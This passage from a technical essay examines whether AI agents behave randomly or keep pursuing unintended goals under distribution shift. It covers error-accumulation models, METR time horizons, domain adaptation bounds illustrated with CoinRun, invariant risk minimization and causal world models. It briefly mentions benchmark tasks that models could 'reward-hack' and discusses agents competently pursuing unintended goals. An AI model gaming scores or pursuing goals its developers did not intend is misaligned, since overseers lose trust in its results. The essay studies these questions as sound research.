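P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

They cite a measurement in which about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Suppose e_key is 0.01 and the other tokens are always right. A 1,000-token answer then has 90 key tokens and is correct about 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent under LeCun's formula. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9 percent, accuracy still decays exponentially with length, only more slowly. A 10,000-token answer would have 900 key tokens and be correct about 0.01 percent of the time.

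In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, reliability avoids exponential decay only if k, the number of critical decisions, grows more slowly than the text. They suppose that even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of these decisions. If k stops growing and e_non, the error rate on the other tokens, becomes negligible, reliability no longer depends on length. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, so their curves are based on arguments from other studies rather than fitted to data.

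They also expect that an error on a key token will often lead to later text that is consistent with that error. For example, a model that misidentifies the murderer early in a summary might interpret every later scene accordingly. The later errors would then depend on the first.

Dependence between errors can also make accuracy fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with only one right output. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short sequences, then dropped to zero around a characteristic length, more steeply than an exponential. The study infers that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. It fitted an accumulation factor, which would equal 1 if errors were independent, and found values from 1.003 to 1.10. Four formulas described the collapse about equally well, so the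 data don't settle its exact shape, but the formulas agreed to within 15 percent on the length at which it happens.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that transformers fail on tasks like long arithmetic because small errors in the attention mechanism, the part of a network that selects which earlier tokens to use, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. They predict accuracy from two numbers, one for the basic noise rate and one for how many wrong tokens are plausible. The predictions agreed very well with the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though they also found deviations. They present this explanation as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses on long tasks, and they show how to write prompts that reduce the errors.

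Both papers support LeCun's view that length matters, at least for tasks where one error ruins the result, but neither supports applying a single error rate to everything a language model writes.

### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, a research organization, measures how well AI systems do on longer tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In January 2026, METR (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The Decoder reported that by May, Claude Mythos Preview had become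 the first model with an estimated horizon above 16 hours.

This growth does not directly test LeCun's formula. If success did decay exponentially with task length, a rise in the horizon from 3.5 to 320 minutes would mean that the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from about 18 percent to 0.2 percent. The formula allows this, since LeCun granted that training can reduce e. Under the same assumption, a system with a 320-minute horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks shorter than five minutes. The measurements do count against the prediction of doom, because the formula sets no useful limit on length if the error rate keeps falling this fast.

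LeCun could reply that the systems METR tests are no longer pure language models, as he says in *Learning Abstractions* of systems that generate many candidate answers and select among them. Tools can also help an agent recover from mistakes, for instance by letting it run a program and read the error message. If that reply is right, the argument may apply to unaided text generation but not to the systems whose behavior matters most for the dispute about risk.

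The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. With the January revision, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

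Horizons also vary greatly with the type of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR says the original tasks mostly involved software and research. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

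The long tasks provide useful but limited evidence about behavior outside the training distribution. An agent that works for hours encounters its own bugs, failed attempts and half-finished files, in combinations that its training data probably never contained. It would rarely finish if every new combination made its behavior erratic, so its success suggests that it can keep working toward one outcome through many small departures from familiar text. But METR's measure does not record how far a task lies from the training data, and software tasks probably resemble much of what developers train models to do. The short horizons in other domains show that competence can drop sharply, but not whether the failures follow a pattern.

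Results on the long tasks are also weak evidence of which outcome an agent would pursue if the intended outcome and another one required different actions. When METR revised its tasks, it changed or removed some because they were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a model could get a good score without doing the work. This makes the scores a better measure of ability, but leaves fewer tasks on which doing the work and earning the score differ. Similarly, when the coin is at the right end of a level, an observer cannot tell whether an agent is pursuing the coin or running to the wall.

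## What domain adaptation theory bounds

An i.i.d. guarantee for ordinary CoinRun levels does not cover levels with the coin on a ledge, but theorems about *domain adaptation* limit how much a model's error can rise when the distribution changes. In domain adaptation, a learner gets labeled examples from one distribution, the *source*, and has to do well on another, the *target*, from which it gets few or no labeled examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from many users' email and then has to work for a new user. It should do reasonably well if people mostly agree on what is spam, even though they get different mail.

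Under suitable assumptions, learning theory can bound how often a model errs on data from outside its training distribution, but the dispute over goal pursuit is mostly about what those errors have in common.

### The bound and its proof

Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the probabilities that a hypothesis h gives a wrong answer in the source and in the target. Let ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) be the probabilities that two hypotheses give different answers. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every h in a set H satisfies

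ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH + λ.

The first term on the right is the source error, which a PAC bound can limit. The second is half the *HΔH-divergence*, which measures how much the disagreement between two hypotheses can change from one domain to the other:

d_HΔH = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|.

If two spam filters always agree on the old users' mail but differ on 30 percent of the new user's, the divergence is at least 0.6. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single hypothesis achieves on both domains:

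λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

It is large if, for example, the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else calls spam, because then no single filter works for both.

For the proof, let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest combined error. If h is wrong about some input, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. This gives a version of the triangle inequality:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

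By the definition of the divergence, the disagreement between h and h* is at most ½ · d_HΔH larger in the target than in the source:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ · d_HΔH.

In the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Combining the three lines gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

Papers differ in where they put the factor of two. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced a distance that also works for other loss functions. When the loss just counts errors, this distance equals half the HΔH-divergence, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*. In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) leave the 2 out of the definition and the ½ out of the bound, which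 gives the same bound. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) leave out the 2 but keep the ½. They call the constant inessential, but their bound as written is too small and can be false.

Training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs gives an estimate of the divergence without target labels. The more easily hypotheses of the relevant kind separate the two, the larger the divergence. Sampling error makes the estimate rough. This error adds about 0.2 to the bound when H has a VC dimension of 10 and there are 100,000 unlabeled inputs from each domain. Estimating λ is harder because λ depends on the correct labels in the target domain. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey contain a similar term.

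### Four rules under one bound

Suppose every source level has its coin at the right end. In the target, half the levels have the coin there and the other half have it on a ledge. An agent's answer is where it ends up, and the correct answer is the coin's location. Ben-David and colleagues consider only two possible answers, but the proof above works for any number.

Let H contain four rules. All four go to the right end when the coin is there, so they differ only on levels where the coin is on the ledge. The patternless rule goes to the ledge in some of these levels and to the right end in the others, depending on a random draw made once for each level.

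| Rule | Behavior when the coin is on a ledge | Source error | Target error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Goes to the ledge | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Patternless | Goes to the ledge or the right end at random | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Right end | Goes to the right end | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Obstacle | Runs into the first obstacle | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The bound on target error is 0.5 for all four rules. Each has a source error of 0, and λ is 0 because the coin rule makes no errors in either domain. The coin rule and the right-end rule always agree in the source and disagree on half the target levels, and no other pair disagrees more. The divergence is 2 · 0.5 = 1, so the bound is 0 + ½ · 1 + 0 = 0.5. (Keeping the ½ but omitting the 2 would give 0.25, which is below the right-end rule's actual target error of 0.5.) Adding more rules to H would not raise the bound, because half the target levels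 are just like source levels, so no pair's rate of disagreement can change by more than 0.5 between source and target.

The right-end rule pursues one outcome in every level, yet it has a higher target error than the patternless rule. The error rate is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent pursues a consistent goal or acts without a pattern. An agent that follows a simple pattern, taking the coin from low ledges and ignoring it on high ones, would have the same 25 percent error as the patternless rule if half the ledges were high.

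The bound also does not show whether the agent stays competent, which is central to the argument about AI risk. Agents following the right-end rule and the obstacle rule miss the coin equally often, but the right-end agent gets past every obstacle to reach an unintended place, while the obstacle agent just fails.

We can also bound competence separately, by letting the answer be whether the agent hits an obstacle. This bound is also 0.5 as long as H contains the obstacle rule, because that rule never hits an obstacle in the source. To get a better bound, we would have to leave such rules out of H, which means assuming that training never produces them. That may be reasonable, but it is an empirical claim about networks.

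If the bound is small, say 0.01, the agent will get the coin in at least 99 percent of target levels, so it will reliably bring about the intended outcome there. Two agents trained separately will end up in different places in at most 2 percent of levels. The theory therefore rules out both noise and unintended goals when the domains are this close. A large bound gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

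### Weighting the source data

A common assumption is *covariate shift*, where the distribution of inputs differs between domains but the probability of each answer for a given input does not. For example, a seven with a bar through it is more common in Europe than in America, but it is a seven in both places. In *concept shift*, the correct answer for a given input changes.

Under covariate shift, one can sometimes calculate the target error from source data by *importance weighting*. Each source example counts in proportion to how much more common it is in the target:

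w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p and q are the probabilities of input x in the source and the target. The average weighted loss in the source then equals the average loss in the target:

E_P[w(X) · ℓ(h(X), Y)] = E_Q[ℓ(h(X), Y)].

Suppose barred sevens make up 0.5 percent of American digits and 5 percent of European ones, and a digit reader misreads 30 percent of barred sevens and 1 percent of everything else. Its error rate on American mail is about 1.1 percent. To predict its error rate on European mail, we give each barred seven a weight of 0.05/0.005 = 10 and every other digit a weight of 0.95/0.995, or about 0.95:

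0.005 · 10 · 0.3 + 0.995 · 0.95 · 0.01 ≈ 0.0245.

So it will misread about 2.5 percent of European digits, and nobody had to label a single one of them to find this out.

Weighting can also change which hypothesis training selects. In an example from Redko and colleagues, the inputs are numbers and the learner can only use rules that answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The source is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 for all others. The threshold with the lowest source error is 0.7, which gets the top tenth wrong. But if the target consists of numbers between 0.9 and 1, this rule gets every target input wrong. With weights, the learner picks a threshold of 1, which is wrong on 20 percent of the source but right on the whole target.

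This works because no threshold fits all the source data, so the learner has to choose which errors to make. If a flexible network fits every training example perfectly, its weighted loss is zero whatever the weights are. The coin rule and the right-end rule both succeed on every training level, so weighting the levels differently cannot make the loss favor one rule over the other.

Weighting becomes unreliable when the source contains few examples of what is common in the target. If only one American digit in 100,000 were a barred seven, each barred seven would have a weight of 5,000. A sample of 100,000 digits would contain one on average. With exactly one in the sample, the estimated error rate would be about 6 percent if the program misread it and 1 percent if it didn't. The weights are also uncertain. Zhao points out in the monograph that estimating them for inputs with many dimensions,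 such as images, is itself an off-distribution problem.

If the source contains no barred sevens, the method fails completely, because the weight would be 0.05/0 and there is no example to apply it to. The weighted average then covers only the other 95 percent of European mail and comes to 0.95 percent, however the program reads barred sevens. The true error rate could be anything from 0.95 percent, if the program reads them all correctly, to 5.95 percent, if it misreads them all. The same calculation gives a range from 0 to 50 percent for any of the four CoinRun rules.

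*Conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one, has a similar limitation. It uses a calibration sample to make the sets large enough to contain the correct answer with, say, 90 percent probability. Zhao notes that this guarantee holds whatever the distribution's shape but fails if the distribution changes, unless one can correct for the change with weights. If developers calibrated the right-end rule on source levels, the sets would need to contain only "right end", which is always correct on those levels but correct only half the time on target levels.

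### Why a better learner would not help

Zhao gives a short proof that no method can fill this gap from source data alone. The proof can be illustrated with two CoinRun worlds that have the same training levels and rewards. In one, the developers want the agent to get the coin, and in the other, they want it to reach the right end. The learner gets identical data in both, so it produces the same agent, or each possible agent with the same probability. But on levels with a ledge coin, whatever the agent does is wrong in at least one world, so its target errors in the two worlds add up to at least 50 percent, and at least one is 25 percent or more. More training levels would not change this, however many were added, and neither would unlabeled target levels, because they don't show what the developers want.

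The patternless rule has an error of exactly 25 percent in both worlds, and no rule has a lower worst-case error. The coin rule and the right-end rule each have a worst-case error of 50 percent. This difference is not a reason to expect random behavior from a trained system, because ordinary training minimizes the loss on the training levels, where all these rules are equally good, and does not account for targets absent from training.

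*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions make success possible. Redko and colleagues summarize the results for three candidates: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, and covariate shift cannot replace either. If the divergence or λ is not small, then for any learner there is a problem that satisfies the remaining two assumptions but on which the learner has at least an even chance of a target error of 50 percent or more.

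One of their examples uses points on a line that belong alternately to the source and the target, which we can picture as numbered houses on a street. Suppose a learner sees the odd-numbered houses from 1 to 199, which are all red, and must predict the color of the even-numbered houses from 2 to 200, which are all blue. It chooses among rules that predict blue for every house below some number and red for the rest. Covariate shift holds, since a house's number always determines its color. The divergence is tiny, because two such rules disagree on a stretch of consecutive numbers, and any stretch contains nearly equal shares of the odd and the even houses. Yet the rule that fits the source perfectly, "all red", is wrong about every target house. The bound allows for this because λ is 1, but the learner cannot discover the value of λ from the colors of the odd houses.

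Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that adaptation can require large samples even under very favorable assumptions. In one theorem that Redko and colleagues restate, the correct answer is the same for every target input, so a single labeled target example would reveal it. Covariate shift holds, and every target input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. Still, with a trillion possible inputs, a learner needs about 775,000 source and target examples in total to get the target error below 10 percent with 90 percent probability.

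Learning is difficult because the source may also contain many inputs with the other label that never occur in the target. If the inputs have no structure to exploit, the learner must find an input that appears in both its labeled source sample and its unlabeled target sample. The number of examples this takes grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, as in the birthday problem. Ben-David and Urner also show that unlabeled target data can help, because in some settings most of the examples can be unlabeled.

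Labeled target data help much more. If developers reward the agent on five randomly chosen target levels, the chance that at least one has a ledge coin is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97 percent, and one such level is enough to tell the coin rule from the right-end rule. Ben-David and colleagues also analyze how to combine a little target data with a lot of source data. According to Redko and colleagues, under that analysis it is best to ignore the source data entirely once there are enough target examples. With a VC dimension of 10 and a combined divergence and λ of 0.5, roughly 40 target examples are enough. This advice comes from minimizing a worst-case bound, and it would be poor for CoinRun, where the agent also learns to dodge obstacles from the source levels.

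### Making the domains look alike

The bound suggests improving adaptation by transforming inputs so that source and target look the same, which makes the divergence disappear. Many methods attempt this by training two networks against each other. The first network transforms each input into an internal representation, and the second learns to predict from that representation which domain the input came from. The first learns to solve the task on source data while making the second fail.

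Zhao and colleagues (a different Zhao from the monograph's author) show that this can backfire even when it fully achieves its aim. In their example, source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half. The rule "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for all source and target inputs.

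Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But the correct output is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. At every point, a rule's output is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. A rule with no source error is therefore wrong on the entire target. The bound still holds because the transformation raised λ from 0 to 1.

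The same thing can happen in CoinRun. If the source and target levels differ only in where the coin is, a network can make them look identical by discarding the coin's position. The divergence then falls from 1 to 0, but λ rises from 0 to 0.5, because no rule that ignores the coin's position can do better than always going to the right end. The bound is still 0.5, but it now comes from λ, which developers cannot estimate without target labels, rather than from the divergence, which they can. Worse, the network can no longer learn to go to the coin, so a method meant to help the agent adapt would have forced it to pursue the unintended outcome.

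The target error therefore depends heavily on which representation training finds, and the matching criterion alone does not determine that. Chuang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a flexible network can match the domains perfectly and get every target answer wrong, while a network restricted to linear transformations gets the target right. They found a milder version of this with real data. For digit images, the target error fell and then rose as they added layers to the part of the network that produces the representation. Too many layers raised the error by 19.8 percent over the best depth in one pair of datasets and by 8.8 percent in another.

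Chuang and colleagues also use models trained in this way to estimate another model's target error without labels. They collect several "check" models that do well on the source and match the domains, then measure how often the model being tested disagrees with them on target inputs. This worked well in their experiments, but it depends on having good check models. If the check models include both the coin rule and the right-end rule, the method flags both rules as possibly wrong on half the target levels. If all the check models go to the right end, the method estimates zero error for an agent that also goes there, because it measures whether the models agree and not whether their behavior is correct.

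### Refusing a target and influencing it

Zhao's 2026 monograph also describes a more recent approach, *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which the learner receives labeled source data and unlabeled target data and must either return a hypothesis with low target error or reject the target. This avoids assuming in advance that the shift is harmless. The learner could detect that half the target levels have their coins somewhere new and that rules with perfect training scores disagree about those levels. It would then reject the target and give no guarantee. But a rejection, like a large bound, is not evidence that the agent's behavior is noise, since the learner would reject the target whether the agent it had trained followed the right-end rule or the patternless one.

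All these results assume that the target distribution is fixed, but in sequential decisions it often isn't. Treating each whole level as one example avoids this problem as long as the agent's behavior does not affect which levels come next.

Suppose it does, and once an agent has missed a coin, the game offers only levels with ledge coins. The coin rule never misses, so half its levels keep their coins at the right end and its error stays at 0. The right-end rule soon misses one, and from then on it errs in every level. The bound still applies to each rule if we use the distribution of levels which that rule produces. For the right-end rule, the long-run divergence is 2 and the bound is 1. If we instead estimated the divergence from unlabeled levels in the coin rule's games, we would get a divergence of 1 and a bound of 0.5, which is too low for the right-end rule. To estimate the divergence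 for a new agent, developers may therefore have to deploy it first or model how the environment will respond. Rodemann and colleagues model the response, but they assume it is continuous, which it isn't in this game.

Deployed language models can create such feedback too. As Zhao notes, users adapt their prompts to a model's outputs, and automated evaluations influence the next version's training data. Zhao offers no bound for this case and recommends continual monitoring instead of a single certification.

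## Invariance, causal models and agents that stay competent under shift

Domain adaptation bounds compare one source with one target. Developers who have data from several sources, or *environments*, can also use methods based on *invariance*, which use only those features of the input whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every environment. The developers hope that this relation will also hold in new environments.

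In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues illustrate the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts, so a network can do well by labelling green landscapes as cows. It then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose, though, that 80 percent of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90 percent in another's. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, while cows have the same shape in both countries.

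Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data, as the creators of the MNIST digit collection did with images from different writers. Shuffling brings the training and test distributions closer together, as the i.i.d. theorems require, but discards the record of what changed from writer to writer.

### Finding causes by comparing environments

Causal relations are good candidates for relations that stay the same under distribution shift. The distribution of a target variable, given all its direct causes, stays the same even if someone intervenes on variables other than the target. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this fact to search for causes. Its method tests every set of variables, keeps the sets whose relation to the target is the same in all environments, and reports the variables that all these sets share.

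For example, suppose warm weather brings people to a beach and the visitors buy ice cream. Let X₁ be the temperature, Y the number of visitors and X₂ the ice cream sales, all measured in suitable units as deviations from their averages:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1,

X₂ = Y + noise with variance s².

We have data from two beaches. The temperature has variance 1 at the first and 4 at the second, and s² is 1 at the first and 3 at the second. The table gives the best prediction of Y from each set of variables, with its expected squared error in brackets.

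| Variables used | First beach | Second beach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2.00) | 0 (5.00) |
| Temperature | X₁ (1.00) | X₁ (1.00) |
| Ice cream sales | 0.67 X₂ (0.67) | 0.63 X₂ (1.88) |
| Both | 0.50 X₁ + 0.50 X₂ (0.50) | 0.75 X₁ + 0.25 X₂ (0.75) |

Only the temperature has the same relation to visitors at both beaches, so the method reports it as the cause. If both datasets came from the same beach, all four sets would pass. They have no variable in common, so the method would report nothing, which is better than reporting a false cause. With limited data, Peters and colleagues use statistical tests that limit the probability of reporting a false cause. They assume that nobody intervened on Y and, for the most part, that no hidden variable influences it.

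Empirical risk minimization on the pooled data gives a different rule, 0.67 X₁ + 0.33 X₂. Its average squared error is 0.67, compared with 1 for the temperature rule, so it looks better in training. If the ice cream stand closes and X₂ is stuck at −30, the pooled rule's squared error rises to about 101, while the temperature rule's stays at 1. The pooled rule's error is large but consistent, since it predicts too few visitors every day, by 10 units give or take about 1.

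### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every set of variables becomes impractical when there are many. With 20 variables there are already more than a million sets. Images pose a further problem, because the stable relations hold between objects and not between pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let a network learn its own features. In *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), a function Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w predicts the answer from them. Training minimizes

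Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments e,

on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for the features Φ in every environment separately. A network that relies on grass fails this condition, because the best way to use grass as a cue differs between the two countries.

The condition is hard to enforce, so in practice they replace it with a penalty. Φ now gives the prediction directly, w is a number that multiplies it, and training minimizes

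Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The pooled beach rule incurs the penalty in both environments. Multiplying its predictions by 1.09 would improve them at the first beach, and multiplying them by 0.975 would improve them at the second. The only linear rules that avoid the penalty at both beaches are the temperature rule and the rule that always predicts the average. The temperature rule has the smaller error of the two, so the first term of the objective favors it.

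### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a modified MNIST. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label with 75 percent accuracy. They also colored each image red or green. The color matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent of test images. A rule that uses only color is therefore right for 85 percent of training images and 10 percent of test images.

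| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Empirical risk minimization on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores color | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM lowered training accuracy somewhat, but it did almost as well in the test as a network that never saw any color. The result of ordinary training matters more for the dispute about noise. If the ordinarily trained network's answers had become random in the test environment, it would have scored about 50 percent. Even on only 1,000 images, random guessing would score below 45 percent less than once in 1,000 tests. The network's accuracy of 17.1 percent is possible only if it followed the color on between 73 and 93 percent of the test images, which means it kept applying a rule it had learned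 in training after the rule had stopped working.

The figures are averages over ten runs. Test accuracy under ordinary training had a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points, so the models learned to follow the same cue in each run.

This is evidence about one kind of shift, in which every combination of shape, color and label in the test also occurs in training, but in different proportions. The images themselves are not off-distribution, so the experiment does not show what the same network would do with a blue digit or a photograph of a cow.

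### Where invariance falls short

With few environments, an unstable relation can look stable by coincidence. Suppose ice cream sales follow visitor numbers more closely than before, with s² equal to 0.22 at the first beach and 0.56 at the second. The best prediction from sales is then 0.9 X₂ at both beaches, and its average squared error is 0.35, compared with 1 for the temperature rule, so IRM would choose ice cream sales. A third beach with a different s² would probably reveal the mistake. The method of Peters and colleagues would detect it with only two beaches, because the size of the errors differs between them. But that test can be too strict. It would also reject temperature if visitor numbers were simply noisier at one beach.

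*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the same thing can happen in classification. A classifier that uses unstable features can satisfy IRM's condition in all training environments and have lower risk than the best truly invariant classifier. With only one training environment, the condition doesn't rule out any features.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that enough environments solve the problem when everything is linear. If the input has d dimensions and the features have r, the proof requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. For an input with 10 stable and 10 unstable dimensions, that is at least 12. They call this number pessimistic because their own experiments with such inputs gave good results with three environments. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear networks.

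Other researchers had less success with the method. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to its own version of colored MNIST and divided the data into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, although training on gray images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles in some experiments, making color the stable cue and shape the unstable one, and found that the version with the penalty failed most clearly in those experiments.

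Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who both co-wrote the IRM paper, also compared methods on more realistic data in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test suite included seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing among trained models. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimization achieved state-of-the-art performance on all seven datasets. They argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among trained models. On Colored MNIST, for example, a developer who chose the model with the highest accuracy in the training environments would pick the one that follows color.

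*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers one explanation for such results. Adding a penalty for instability can make a model worse at the task, in old and new environments alike. The paper therefore minimizes the penalty only among models that ordinary training could have produced, and it reports improvements on most problems. This approach cannot be right for every problem, because on Colored MNIST a network has to make more training errors to stop relying on color.

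Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested another reason why ordinary training often does well. In many tasks, people label images in much the same way everywhere, so some rule has zero error in every environment. Ordinary training then has the right objective, although it may need data from many environments to find that rule.

The same reasoning shows that invariance can't separate two goals that lead to the same behavior in every training environment, as in CoinRun. A rule with zero loss in every environment satisfies IRM's condition, since no classifier can do better. So whenever a perfect rule exists, IRM and empirical risk minimization have exactly the same solutions. Suppose we sort the training levels into environments by difficulty or scenery, and the coin is at the right end in all of them. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right end" both have zero loss everywhere, so both satisfy the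 condition. If some environment did include misplaced coins, the right-end rule would have a positive loss there, and ordinary training would already favor the coin rule. Invariance helps against a cue that works better on average but less consistently across environments.

### What a competent agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its decisions alone. An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

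For example, suppose an agent decides each day whether to move a herd off a field below a dam. Compared with leaving the herd, moving it gains 3 units of utility if the field floods and loses 1 if it doesn't. If a flood has probability f, moving the herd gains 3f − (1 − f) = 4f − 1 on average, so an optimal agent moves it when f is above 25 percent.

Suppose we know these utilities and want to find out what the agent has learned about p, the probability of a flood when the dam's gate is open. We announce that someone will open the gate with probability q and will otherwise seal off the field so that it stays dry. The probability of a flood is then pq. We vary q and watch for the point at which the agent starts to move the herd. There pq must equal 0.25, so

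p = 0.25/q.

If the agent switches at q = 0.5, then p is 50 percent. We can do the same with the gate closed. If a closed gate makes floods unlikely, we mix this case with a guaranteed flood instead of a dry field, so the agent still has a reason to switch.

Say the flood probability is 10 percent with the gate closed, compared with 50 percent with it open. Then the gate affects flooding. Finally, we leave the gate alone and find an overall flood probability of 20 percent. The gate must be open on a quarter of all days, since 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.2. We now have the whole causal model, although we saw only the agent's decisions about the herd.

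The full proof works backward in the same way, from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. If the agent isn't quite optimal, the reconstruction becomes less precise. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and our estimate of p would lie between about 45 and 56 percent.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

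- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or moving an object a set distance.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it must learn for known shifts it must also learn for unknown ones.
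- The utility function is known and does not change.
- No single decision is best in all circumstances.
- The agent's decision does not influence the variables that determine its utility. Moving the herd doesn't affect the flood, but a CoinRun agent's moves do change its surroundings.

Even then, the theorem allows for rare exceptions where the numbers happen to cancel out. Richens and Everitt expected they could drop the last assumption. Friedl and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the result to agents whose decisions do have such influence.

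The theorem also limits what an agent can learn from i.i.d. data. Suppose an agent has seen any number of ordinary days at the dam, on which the gate was open 25 percent of the time, with floods on half of those days and on 10 percent of the others. These data could arise because opening the gate causes floods, or because the operator tends to open it in response to floods and it has no effect on the field. If someone now opens the gate for reasons unrelated to flooding, the probability of a flood is 50 percent in the first case, so the agent should move the herd, but 20 percent in the second, so it should leave the herd where it is. No learner can get both cases right from these data, so an agent that copes with this shift must have had other data or a lucky inductive bias.

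Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its policy, the full list of its decisions for every shift, contains the same information as one. They do not show that the agent stores such a model in any recognizable form. Any mechanism that produced the right decisions, even a huge lookup table, would satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also describes what an agent must know if it is competent. It doesn't show that training produces competent agents, and Richens and Everitt say that training an agent with a simple reward may not be enough. A skeptic could even use the theorem to argue that agents must fail under some shifts if training never gives them causal models. That would be a good argument against robust competence, but it wouldn't show that the agents' behavior would be random, since the network that followed color on Colored MNIST failed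 badly without being random.

There is some evidence that training can produce models of this kind. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution. The experiment covered only one network in a small world with fixed rules, so it doesn't show that such models are common.

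### How far known behavior limits new behavior

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an observer can predict what an agent that acts on a model of the world will do after a shift. Their observer has seen the agent's decisions and their results in one environment but cannot look inside the agent. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its causal model predicts will have the highest expected utility, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the known environment.

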